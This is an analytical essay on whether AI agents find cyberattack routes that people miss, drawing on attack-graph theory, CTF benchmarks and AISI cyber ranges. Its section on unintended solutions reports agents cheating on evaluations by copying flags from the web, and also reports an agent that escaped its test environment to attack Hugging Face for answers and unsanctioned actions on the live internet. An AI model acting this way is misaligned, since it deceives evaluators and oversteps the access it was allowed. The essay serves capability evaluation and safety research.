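In their example, an outsider wants to control a machine behind a firewall. The firewall blocks outside connections to this machine, but a second machine inside the network can connect to it. Both run the same remote-login program, and no program on the network has a known flaw, so an ordinary attack graph shows no route. If the second machine accepts logins from anywhere, k is 1, because a single flaw in the login program would let the attacker into both. If it accepts logins only from approved addresses, k is 2. The administrator can restrict logins this way without knowing what the flaws might be.

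Calculating k is NP-hard in general, but a program can check in polynomial time whether k reaches a fixed threshold such as three. MulVAL can run a similar test by assuming that programs have flaws. On a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, it took 12 seconds to test each flaw alone and 273 seconds to test every pair. Twenty programs make 190 pairs but 15,504 sets of five, so testing every set of five would take about six hours at the same speed per set.

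A high k protects a network only while zero-days are rare. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of holding a usable zero-day in any given program, and the chances are independent. An attack that needs two zero-days succeeds one time in a hundred. If AI raises the chance for each program to one in two, the same attack succeeds one time in four, and the network would need a k of 7 to bring the odds below one in a hundred. Wang and colleagues recognised that defenders need a larger k when more zero-days are available. AI could therefore defeat a carefully designed network by finding familiar kinds of flaw more easily, without combining them in any way that would surprise a red team.

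The count is also accurate only if the model of the network is. If the administrator forgets a machine or doesn't know about a shared password, the true k may be lower than the calculated one.

### What limits a red team

Deciding whether one weakness could lead to another might mean reading a configuration file or remembering how two products interact. Even if each decision took only two minutes, a tester would need about 82 hours, or two working weeks, to check the 2,450 possible links between 50 weaknesses. With 500 weaknesses, there are 249,500 possible links, and checking them would take about four years. There can therefore be too many combinations for people to check, even before they start assembling links into chains.

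A penetration test rarely lasts more than a few weeks, and its scope may exclude the supplier or office building through which a real attacker would come. Testers also specialise, so someone who knows web applications well may not recognise how an attacker could use a setting in the company's cloud storage. Testers who have often succeeded with stolen passwords will naturally look for those first.

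Experts can reply that they don't need to judge every link, because they know which ones to ignore. Small examples support this. In a three-machine network that Ammann and colleagues analysed, only 8 of 30 possible steps contributed to any attack on the target, and these formed three chains. On a real network with 700 users, MulVAL's developers found four known vulnerabilities on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a way in. The administrators fixed that one and left the other three, whose fixes would have required restarting machines that had been running for months. Experts can also treat a hundred identical machines as one.

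Their pruning depends on assumptions, however. The administrators could ignore the other three flaws because an attacker would need an account on those machines to use them, and only trusted people had accounts. Someone who stole a trusted user's password could use all three. Experts' assumptions hold most of the time, so they usually prune well, but a chain they fail to anticipate is likely to include something they had good reason to dismiss.

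### What AI could add

Language models can do some of the work that attack-graph programs left to people. They can read source code, manuals and configuration files and infer that one thing makes another possible, even if nobody has written a rule for it. Several research projects now divide the work this way. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026), language models write rules for building attack graphs like MulVAL's. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses them to generate attack paths in a standard language for planning programs, and *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) gives an AI penetration tester a database in which to reason about chains of exploits. If the older programs are good at assembling chains, the models will probably contribute most by finding the individual links.

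A model can also draw on many specialities at once, which matters most for links between products that different experts look after, and it doesn't get bored. A hundred agents, each taking two minutes per link, would get through the 249,500 links in about 83 hours. Models get further on a task when they have larger budgets, as the section "Simulated company networks" shows.

But a model that proposes links will also propose false ones. Suppose each of the 500 weaknesses leads to three others, and a model finds all 1,500 of these links but wrongly accepts 1% of the other possible links. Its list would contain about 2,480 false links. If someone built a chain of five weaknesses from four links on the list, all four would be real only about one time in fifty.

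*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares attack graphs drawn by language models and by human experts, and illustrates some of the errors. One graph by o3, an older OpenAI model, was accurate and complete but was based on the assumption that every flaw could be exploited without trial and error. Another graph in the comparison marked some things as vulnerable when they were not. An agent can remove false links by testing them. Failed attempts carry little risk on a private copy of a program, but on a live network each one may set off an alarm.

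All this makes the second premise plausible but does not establish it. The section "AI agents and human testers on the same systems" covers the direct comparisons.

### Move 37

People who expect AI to surprise defenders often cite AlphaGo's move 37, as Schneier did in 2021. The rules of Go are fixed and completely known. After 36 moves, about 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, and any beginner could have pointed to the one AlphaGo chose. Experts would have dismissed it as a poor move, so AlphaGo's advantage was in judging moves that everyone could see.

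The analogy therefore supports one version of the claim, in which an AI system follows a route that experts knew about or could easily have listed but had dismissed. TrustedSec observed the same kind of mistake when it noted that people search the parts of a program they expect to be interesting.

AlphaGo's example doesn't show that AI can discover links that nobody has recorded, because the rules of Go already define every legal move. An attacker on a company network, unlike a Go player, sees only part of the system and has no full list of possible moves. AlphaGo could also practise on a perfect copy of the game as often as its developers liked. An attacker can run a copy of a widely used program and test it millions of times, but seldom has an exact copy of a company's network. The analogy therefore fits the search for flaws in popular software better than the search for routes through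 a particular organisation.

### Searching more or reasoning differently

When an AI system finds an attack chain that people missed, it may have checked more links of the kinds people already consider, or it may have found a kind they would not have thought of. Defenders can match a longer search by paying for more hours of work or by running the same model themselves, but more hours would not help a red team whose way of reasoning never reaches the link.

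Researchers could use an attack-graph program as one way to tell the difference. They could give it the facts about the network and its existing rules, then check whether its output includes the AI system's chain. If it does, the AI system added no new link, and conventional software would have found the chain. If it doesn't, they could identify the missing link and investigate how the AI system found it. A link that can be inferred only by combining facts about several products is better evidence of lateral reasoning than one described deep in a long manual, which suggests patient reading.

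Another test is to limit the AI system to as many attempts as a red team makes in two weeks. If it stops finding unusual chains, it probably found them before by making more attempts. If it still tries the same unusual chains within a few attempts, it is choosing attacks differently from people. In both tests, the red team should include specialists in several fields.

Codex found the HTTP/2 Bomb by chaining old techniques. It may have tried many combinations, or it may have had some reason to expect this one to work.

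## Capture-the-flag tests

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security puzzle in which a text string, the flag, is hidden behind one or more vulnerabilities, and the solver has to recover it. Security professionals and students compete at these puzzles, and AI companies and governments now use them to measure how well AI agents hack. The scores are mainly relevant to the second premise, that AI systems can examine more attack chains than people can, or different ones, because an agent has to find the individual steps of an attack before it can chain them together.

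### How the tests work

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) turns 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions into a test that researchers can run on any AI agent. Each task gives the agent a goal, some files and often a server to attack. The agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with hacking tools installed. It enters commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A short program scores the attempt 1 if the answer matches the flag and 0 if it doesn't, without checking how the agent got the answer.

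An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators usually run each task several times. Some report the average success rate. Others count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which gives a higher figure.

Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times are better than an author's guess because they come from real competitors, but they describe the fastest team and may include hours when nobody was working on the task.

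In 2024, the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of Cybench's 40 tasks (17.5%) on a single attempt. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Two years later, *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded on 92.9% of attempts and solved 97.0% of the tasks within ten attempts. If its failures had been due to chance, ten attempts would have been enough to solve practically every task, so roughly one of the 40 was probably still beyond it. Meta now uses Cybench only to decide whether a model is good enough for more realistic tests.

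Part of the gain came from larger budgets. The agents of 2024 had 15 turns and could usually write at most 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Muse Spark typically needed about 20,000 tokens to solve a task and several hundred thousand for the hardest ones.

### Whether the scores still separate models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty, based on how much experience a human would need. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, apprentice tasks need less than a year of experience and expert tasks typically need more than ten years. No model completed an expert task before April 2025.

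A year later, models were completing most of the expert tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average success rates in spring 2026 of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had put Mythos Preview at 73% a few weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points means little. The 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 is more informative. The leading models have all solved every one of the easiest tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks no longer distinguish between them.

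In July 2026, AISI could still use its short tasks to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By September, tests of this kind were becoming too easy for the strongest models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 challenges in one suite at least once. On Irregular's harder test, which uses real software with no planted flaws, most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved.

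Models' scores still vary widely on some older suites. In an April 2026 study that Shapira describes, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of 200 university-level tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 13.5%, with the same agent software and limits. But Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 42.5% to 52% when the researchers gave it a computer with more hacking tools installed. Scores are therefore comparable only if the tools, the number of attempts and the budget were the same.

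### Live contests

In a live contest, the organisers publish new tasks and the agents compete against human teams. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, entered GPT-5 in three such contests in 2025. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that the researchers pasted each task into ChatGPT or gave it to the coding agent Codex. When ChatGPT's answer failed, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake.

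In the most prestigious of the three contests, GPT-5 finished 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one task. It finished 49th of 474 in another and 43rd of 518 in the third. The tasks were new, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised the answers (see "How capability and novelty are measured"). These results are good evidence that a publicly available model was better at these puzzles than most people who enter elite contests.

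A team's rank in one contest is evidently a poor measure of how much better it is than others. In the main contest, the teams ranked third and seventh in the world finished 24th and 26th, just above and below GPT-5. GPT-5 was in the top three for a third of that contest before it slipped. Claude fell further when Anthropic entered it in a contest for technology companies in June 2025. It solved 13 of 30 tasks in the first hour and was in 4th place, but it solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. In two of the hardest contests that year, it solved nothing.

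These results fit a model that quickly solves whatever it can and then gets stuck. They don't suggest that it found routes people couldn't. Palisade closely studied one cryptography task because few teams had solved it. GPT-5 solved it in 35 minutes. The 32 human teams that solved it took a median of almost six hours, but the fastest took 25 minutes.

By 2026, many of the human teams were using AI. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, where 16 teams solved every task. The top ten had automated the whole process and solved most tasks within minutes of release. The article's author, who had come 5th alone the year before, estimated that the same performance without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026.

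Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports a similar change in a large contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Three teams solved every task in 2025 and 15 did in 2026, though the organisers had also changed the tasks. Of the top 25 teams, 17 used AI agents. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* warns that this does not prove the agents caused the high ranks, since the best teams may have been the first to adopt them.

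An earlier Hack The Box contest, in November 2025, gave the same tasks to teams with AI and teams without it. The teams with AI solved tasks at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%. One human team solved all 36 tasks, while the best AI team solved 32, so the best people could still find routes that the best AI team missed. Later contests will allow the same comparison only if their organisers keep some teams from using AI.

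### What an ordinary solve proves

The author of a capture-the-flag (CTF) task knows how to solve it. Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution to each task to prove that it was solvable. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a set of tasks that an experienced penetration tester solved before any model tried them. The author has therefore anticipated any attack that follows the intended solution, however hard the task or fast the model.

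An AI agent's route through a task could still be unanticipated by the other contestants. A contest provides much of what the definition of an unanticipated attack requires: a named group of people with the same information and a fixed amount of time. If an agent solved a task that hundreds of competent teams had seriously attempted without success, its route would be unanticipated in the weak sense relative to those teams. Contest organisers could look for such cases in their records, although they would have to separate teams that tried and failed from teams that never opened the task.

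The published evidence on what agents miss suggests the opposite. Shapira describes a 2026 study in which researchers gave several agent designs 30 new web tasks covering 14 kinds of flaw. The best designs solved 19. The planning part of the system identified the right kind of flaw in 23 tasks, and the agent failed to exploit it in only four of those. None of the designs recognised the flaw in the other seven, where a human author had seen a connection that the agents missed. Agents had particular trouble with flaws in an application's business logic, which a tester can notice only by understanding what the application is supposed to do. Mosk's study of corporate disclosures suggests that stronger models help with such flaws, so the weakness may not last.

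### Unintended solutions

An agent can surprise a task's author by getting the flag through a route the author didn't plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, searched the records of its evaluations for such cases. It found that GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks three times, and OpenAI's earlier model o3 once, by finding published solutions on the internet. It also found that agents had obtained one flag from a configuration file where somebody had accidentally left it.

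A third kind of case came from CVE-Bench, a related test in which the agent must exploit a known flaw to produce an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. On several of the 15 tasks that CAISI examined, models produced the effect without exploiting the flaw.

Shapira reports that when one team gave its agent web search, the agent's score on a public benchmark rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The team's logs contained 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from the web.

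AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of task attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), counting both successful and failed cheating. AISI's staff also read the records of its published evaluations, and as far as they know no successful cheating inflated the scores.

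Few of these cases support the claim. Looking up a published solution isn't an attack on the target. The flag in the configuration file was unanticipated by the test's designers in the weak sense, but a human tester would probably have found it too. The CVE-Bench cases are better evidence, since the agents attacked the server by a route its designers had failed to close. However, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the loopholes were probably easy to find. In the one case CAISI describes in detail, the model overwhelmed the server, which is one of the oldest forms of attack.

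In more elaborate cases, agents attacked something other than the puzzle. AISI once set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI acknowledges that it could have worked against less secure systems.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reports that the attack took roughly 17,600 actions and that the agent was trying to get the benchmark's answers. In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two challenges with internet access deliberately switched on. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances. AISI knows of no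 resulting harm.

Evaluators had anticipated the general approach of these attacks because they already knew that models try to steal answers, and CAISI had listed several earlier examples in November 2025. The designers of the OpenAI test presumably hadn't foreseen the particular route to Hugging Face, or they would have closed it, so that chain is a reasonable candidate for an unanticipated attack in the weak sense. Nobody has published what a red team would have predicted if OpenAI had asked one beforehand.

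These counts also lack a human baseline. Human CTF contestants look for shortcuts too, and without knowing how often they find them, nobody can tell whether AI agents find more shortcuts or stranger ones.

Evaluators have a good reason to discard unintended solutions. CAISI argues that a test stops measuring the intended skill when a model gets the flag some other way, even if the model broke no explicit rule. But the discarded attempts are the relevant evidence on whether AI finds routes its testers didn't foresee. Sorting them would take little work, since CAISI's review software already has a label for unintended solutions. An evaluator could publish each one by type and ask a few experienced testers, who had seen only the task, to list the shortcuts they would expect.

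### Short and tidy puzzles

Sceptics object that CTF tasks are too short and tidy to be strong evidence about real attacks. The agent knows that a flaw exists, has a clear goal, can confirm success at once and faces no penalty for wrong guesses. On a real network, most places an attacker looks contain nothing useful. A CTF score doesn't measure how many false leads an agent would pursue there, because every task has a solution. AISI cautions that even its expert tasks "only test specific skills in isolation".

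Supporters of the tests can reply that they isolate skills on purpose. An attacker who can't exploit a single flaw can't complete a chain that depends on it, so a low score is good evidence that a model would fail at multi-step attacks. Some of the puzzles also involve more than one step, such as a Cybench task that requires the agent to combine an exposed password with a bug in the login check.

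The reply is right about low scores, but high scores are harder to interpret. Suppose an attack chain has five steps, each as hard as an expert task, and a model has a 71.4% chance of completing each one. If the chances are independent, the model has about a 19% chance of completing the whole chain (0.714<sup>5</sup>). If it can safely try each step twice, its chance rises to about 92% per step and 65% for the chain.

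A second try helps only when the first failure was bad luck, and the model may always fail some expert tasks. On the other hand, real attack chains often consist of much easier steps, such as logging in with a password left in a file. The calculation also assumes that someone has divided the attack into five puzzles and told the model where each one is. An attacker on a company network has to work that out alone.

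## Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines for practising or testing attacks and defence. Because an agent on a range has to find its own way through the network, ranges are the main test of the fourth premise, that AI systems can carry out attack chains against defended systems. They are relevant to the third premise, that AI finds routes people would not foresee, only if the designers did not build the route the agent takes.

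AISI runs the best-documented ranges. It first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks, but these poorly represented the monitoring that defenders do, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. The institute set out to build ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

### Ranges with a planted route

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., March 2026) reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on two of AISI's ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and the agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. Its planted route, the attack chain that the designers built in, has 32 steps. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that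 runs a factory or power station. Its planted route has seven steps. On both ranges the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, so neither tests how well a model breaks in from outside.

The researchers counted the steps the agent completed in each run. If they had recorded only success or failure, all seven models would have scored zero. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the data, the 32 steps of The Last Ones fall into nine milestones, such as gaining access to a new part of the network.

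Counting completed steps overstates how close the models of early 2026 came to finishing the attack, because the steps they didn't reach would take a human expert longer on average. In the best run, the agent completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Folkerts and colleagues estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 hours for the whole attack (43%). That is an average of 16 minutes for each step the agent completed and 48 minutes for each of the ten it didn't reach.

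It is also hard to tell from the count why an agent stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a stalled agent may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may have the skill but be unable to keep a long plan going.

The main drawback for studying unanticipated attacks is that the steps all lie on the route the designers planted. An agent that spent its whole run on a route they had missed would appear to be stuck unless it reached the goal. Evaluators would have to read the record of the run to notice the new route.

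Professionals already know the planted routes well. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges in the study. A SpecterOps brochure (2026) advertises ranges for AI based on attack paths that its staff have carried out against real clients, which it calls "our 'greatest hits' of enterprise compromise techniques". If AISI's ranges follow the same practice, a model that completes The Last Ones by its planted route has repeated an attack that at least one red team has already used. This would be good evidence that the model can carry out a long attack chain, but no evidence that it can find one that professionals would not anticipate.

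### What larger budgets buy

With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

Larger budgets helped too. Folkerts and colleagues found that performance grew log-linearly with the number of tokens, which means that multiplying the budget by a fixed amount adds a roughly fixed number of steps:

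steps ≈ a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* are constants that differ between models, and *b* is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase in budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off. To get this improvement, the person running the agent needs money for a longer run but no particular skill. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in runs this long the agent's software condenses the earlier record.

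Log-linear growth also means that each step takes more tokens than the last. Suppose a model completes ten steps with 10 million tokens and gains 5.9 more with each tenfold increase. Each further step then raises the total budget required by about 48%. To complete all 32 steps, the model would need about 54 billion tokens, if the pattern held that far beyond any tested budget. At AISI's figure of roughly $85 per 100 million tokens for Opus 4.6, the run would cost about $45,000. A government might pay that for one important target, but a criminal attacking thousands of companies would not.

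The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps happened at the same budget of 10 million tokens, so the later models didn't improve by searching for longer. The step counts don't show whether they chose better routes or only made fewer mistakes on the familiar one.

The figures for the highest token limits are the least certain. AISI ran several of the older models fifteen times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million. The institute still expects performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models, which benefit more from high limits than older ones did. A test with a fixed token limit may therefore underestimate the newest models the most.

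### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

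The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence that Mythos Preview improved. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because the best models had made little progress on it a few months earlier. AISI concluded that a developer can make a model noticeably better at hacking without announcing a new model.

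The Decoder reported that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones in AISI's published results. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which completed less of the attack. Private testers also saw rapid improvement. The average success rate on Irregular's scenario tests rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

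None of these attacks met much resistance. According to AISI's July report, its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and models lost no points for setting off alerts. The results therefore support only part of the fourth premise, because they show that models can carry out long attack chains but not that they can do so against a defended system.

### Fourteen hours or twenty

Folkerts and colleagues estimated that a human would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones. Four months later, AISI estimated roughly 20 hours and did not explain the change.

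Both figures are estimates of how long an expert would need, which probably explains the difference. Experts who have never done a task can easily disagree by 40% about how long it would take, and two estimates by the same expert might differ by as much. AISI may also have changed the range or counted different work, such as the time an attacker spends on false leads, but it has not said so.

AISI has better data on its short tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and estimated the times for the rest, though it warns that these estimates could be too high or too low. It had only a few timings for the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more. An attack on a whole network takes even longer, so testing people on it costs more.

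The discrepancy has little effect on comparisons between models, because they all faced the same range. It matters more when someone uses the hours to compare models with people. A human baseline would require skilled people to attempt the same range under comparable conditions, and an estimate of 14 or 20 hours is no substitute. Without a baseline, nobody knows what share of experts would finish The Last Ones, or whether they would take the planted route.

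### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from a range that comes much closer to testing the claim. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as AISI's hardest so far, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network that people designed to be secure.

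Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network has three separate parts, for ordinary business, management, and research and development. Its protections include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. The agent started without login credentials. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part, and the testers didn't tell it how to do this.

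AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the security of the design. The process included threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack a system and how, then choose defences to match. Whether these designers foresaw an attack is a much better test of anticipation than whether a typical puzzle's author did, because they were trying to leave no way into Zero Energy, while a puzzle's author leaves one deliberately. At least some of the designers also attack company networks for a living.

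The Zero Energy range had no planted route, so nobody knew in advance whether an attacker could get through it. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible.

Two of the three models that AISI tested removed this doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, and the median cost was $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, reached the goal in all 11 of the runs it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. A computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut its twelfth run short.

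Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. But even a 78% success rate would be far higher than the best published rate on The Last Ones, a much less secure network.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although it had come close to completing The Last Ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model that can follow a well-known type of attack route may not be able to find its own. It also supports AISI's judgement that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones, though AISI can't say by how much.

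When AISI published the results, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is useful evidence about what the designers foresaw, because they would hardly have expected the range to last if they had known of an easy way in. But de Zoete wrote this after the models had succeeded, and his statement concerns whether they would get in rather than how.

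### Hypotheses, experiments and tools

AISI reported that the two Astra models treated the network as a research problem. They designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the services they were attacking, and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built their own tools or repaired existing ones. Their work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography. AISI had not seen models do this on any of its earlier ranges.

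This is some of the best published evidence for lateral reasoning. Few human specialists know all three of those fields well, and a red team might divide them between several people. The description is also evidence against the models having simply tried every known technique until one worked. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used fewer than 100 million tokens on Zero Energy, while older models could use that many on The Last Ones without finishing it.

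The behaviour was new on AISI's ranges, but human security researchers form and test hypotheses every day. Models may also have had some of this ability already without showing it on earlier ranges such as The Last Ones. Those ranges contained routes that an attacker could follow with established techniques, so a model had little reason to do original research.

AISI's description also doesn't establish how novel the attacks were. Zorz writes that the models devised new techniques, and Thesis9 reports AISI's phrase "original and experimental security research". Either description could apply to a new flaw of a known kind or to a new kind of technique. Independent experts would have to compare each step with what security professionals already knew in November 2026 to determine which it was.

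The results add evidence that was missing from the case for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which the company could not rule out in August but had not confirmed. Under the rating's "novel strategies" condition, a model must manage the whole attack "given only a high level desired goal". AISI concluded from Zero Energy that both Astra models can devise and carry out a new attack of this sort. The network was hardened and the models had only a goal, so those parts of the condition are well supported. The attacks were also new, at least to AISI's designers.

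Twelve successful runs may include fewer than twelve different attacks. If most of them relied on the same weakness, the designers overlooked one thing and the model found it repeatedly. AISI could learn more by closing every route the models used and running the models again. If the designers had made only one mistake, this would secure the range, but a model that kept finding new routes after each repair would show something more general about what people overlook.

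### Safeguards, defenders and a setup error

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the refusals and filters that limit help with hacking. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The results therefore show the model's capabilities, but not what a member of the public could get it to do.

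Switching the safeguards off was the right choice because the claim concerns what AI systems could discover. Safeguards also protect defenders only until a comparable model is available without them, and people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards permanently. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind on ranges, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027, although AISI has warned that the past gap may not predict how soon they will catch up with the latest jumps.

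The lack of active defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI watched the alerts or responded to them. As Thesis9 points out, the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. In this respect the range resembled the attack graphs described under "Whether the number of combinations defeats people", which rest on the assumption that attackers never lose what they have gained.

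An attacker that gets faster with each new model gives defenders less time to react, even if its route stays the same. If a company's security staff had a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish undisturbed about 11% of the time. That would rise to 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 76% at the speed of its fastest run. The 5% is an invented figure, and an agent that runs many noisy experiments might attract attention much sooner.

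AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they could skip breaking into the machines at its edge. The models still had no credentials, but AISI judged that they effectively started with a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence about how the models move through a secure network, but weaker evidence about whether they could have entered it.

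The error also complicates the question of whether the attacks were unanticipated. The designers did not foresee any part of a route that depended on the error, but only because they did not know the error was there. A competent human tester would probably have found the opening as well. The rest of the route is more interesting, because the models still had to get from that opening to control of the research machines, and nobody had planted a way to do it. AISI plans to separate these two parts in the next version of the range by testing one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

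Defenders of the result can fairly say that real networks are full of such errors and that attackers routinely exploit them.

Unlike a real company's network, the range was also small and had no cloud services, employees or outdated equipment. The models therefore had less to search, but they also had fewer opportunities, since they couldn't trick an employee or find a password that someone had reused. AISI also had to turn off a group of built-in Windows protections that ran poorly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. If a route relied on a flaw that one of those updates fixed, other people already knew about the flaw when the models used it.

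Some of the limits worked against the models, which had no internet access and no human partner. AISI also did not try to find the best possible agent software. It calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

### The missing human red team

Thesis9, Zorz and Constantin describe the Zero Energy test without mentioning any attempt by a human red team, and AISI appears not to have arranged one. Some news coverage compared the five months people spent on the range with the five hours of the fastest run. Thesis9 rightly objects that people spent those months building the network, not breaking into it. The time taken to build a network doesn't show how long a person would need to break into it.

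No human attempted the test, so it shows only that the attacks were unanticipated in the weak sense, relative to the designers. The designers had five months and complete information about their own design, but they did not foresee the routes well enough to close them. This is a stronger result than most unintended solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, because the designers were looking for ways in. Some of them had experience attacking companies, and the security review gave other experts a chance to notice what they had missed.

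It doesn't show that expert attackers would have missed the attacks. The designers of Zero Energy also had to make the network work, and they would naturally have trusted controls they had chosen. Companies hire outside red teams because builders overlook weaknesses that newcomers notice. A good red team might have found the same route in a week, and Zero Energy would then be an example of AI doing what red teams already do, but more cheaply.

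The designers may even have thought of the route and wrongly believed that a control blocked it, in which case they anticipated the attack but misjudged their defence. AISI could check its own files to see whether the models' routes appear in the designers' threat model, which should list the attacks they had in mind. If the list has only a general entry, such as an attacker gaining an administrator's privileges, whether the designers foresaw a route depends on how specific an entry must be to count.

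To test the strong sense, AISI could hire several red teams that had not read the technical report. Each team would need specialists in the fields the models drew on, and would start from the same position, with the same goal and setup error. In a typical two-week engagement, each tester would have about 80 working hours, more than five times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The teams would also record the routes they considered and rejected, since a team that gets in by another route may have noticed the model's and preferred its own.

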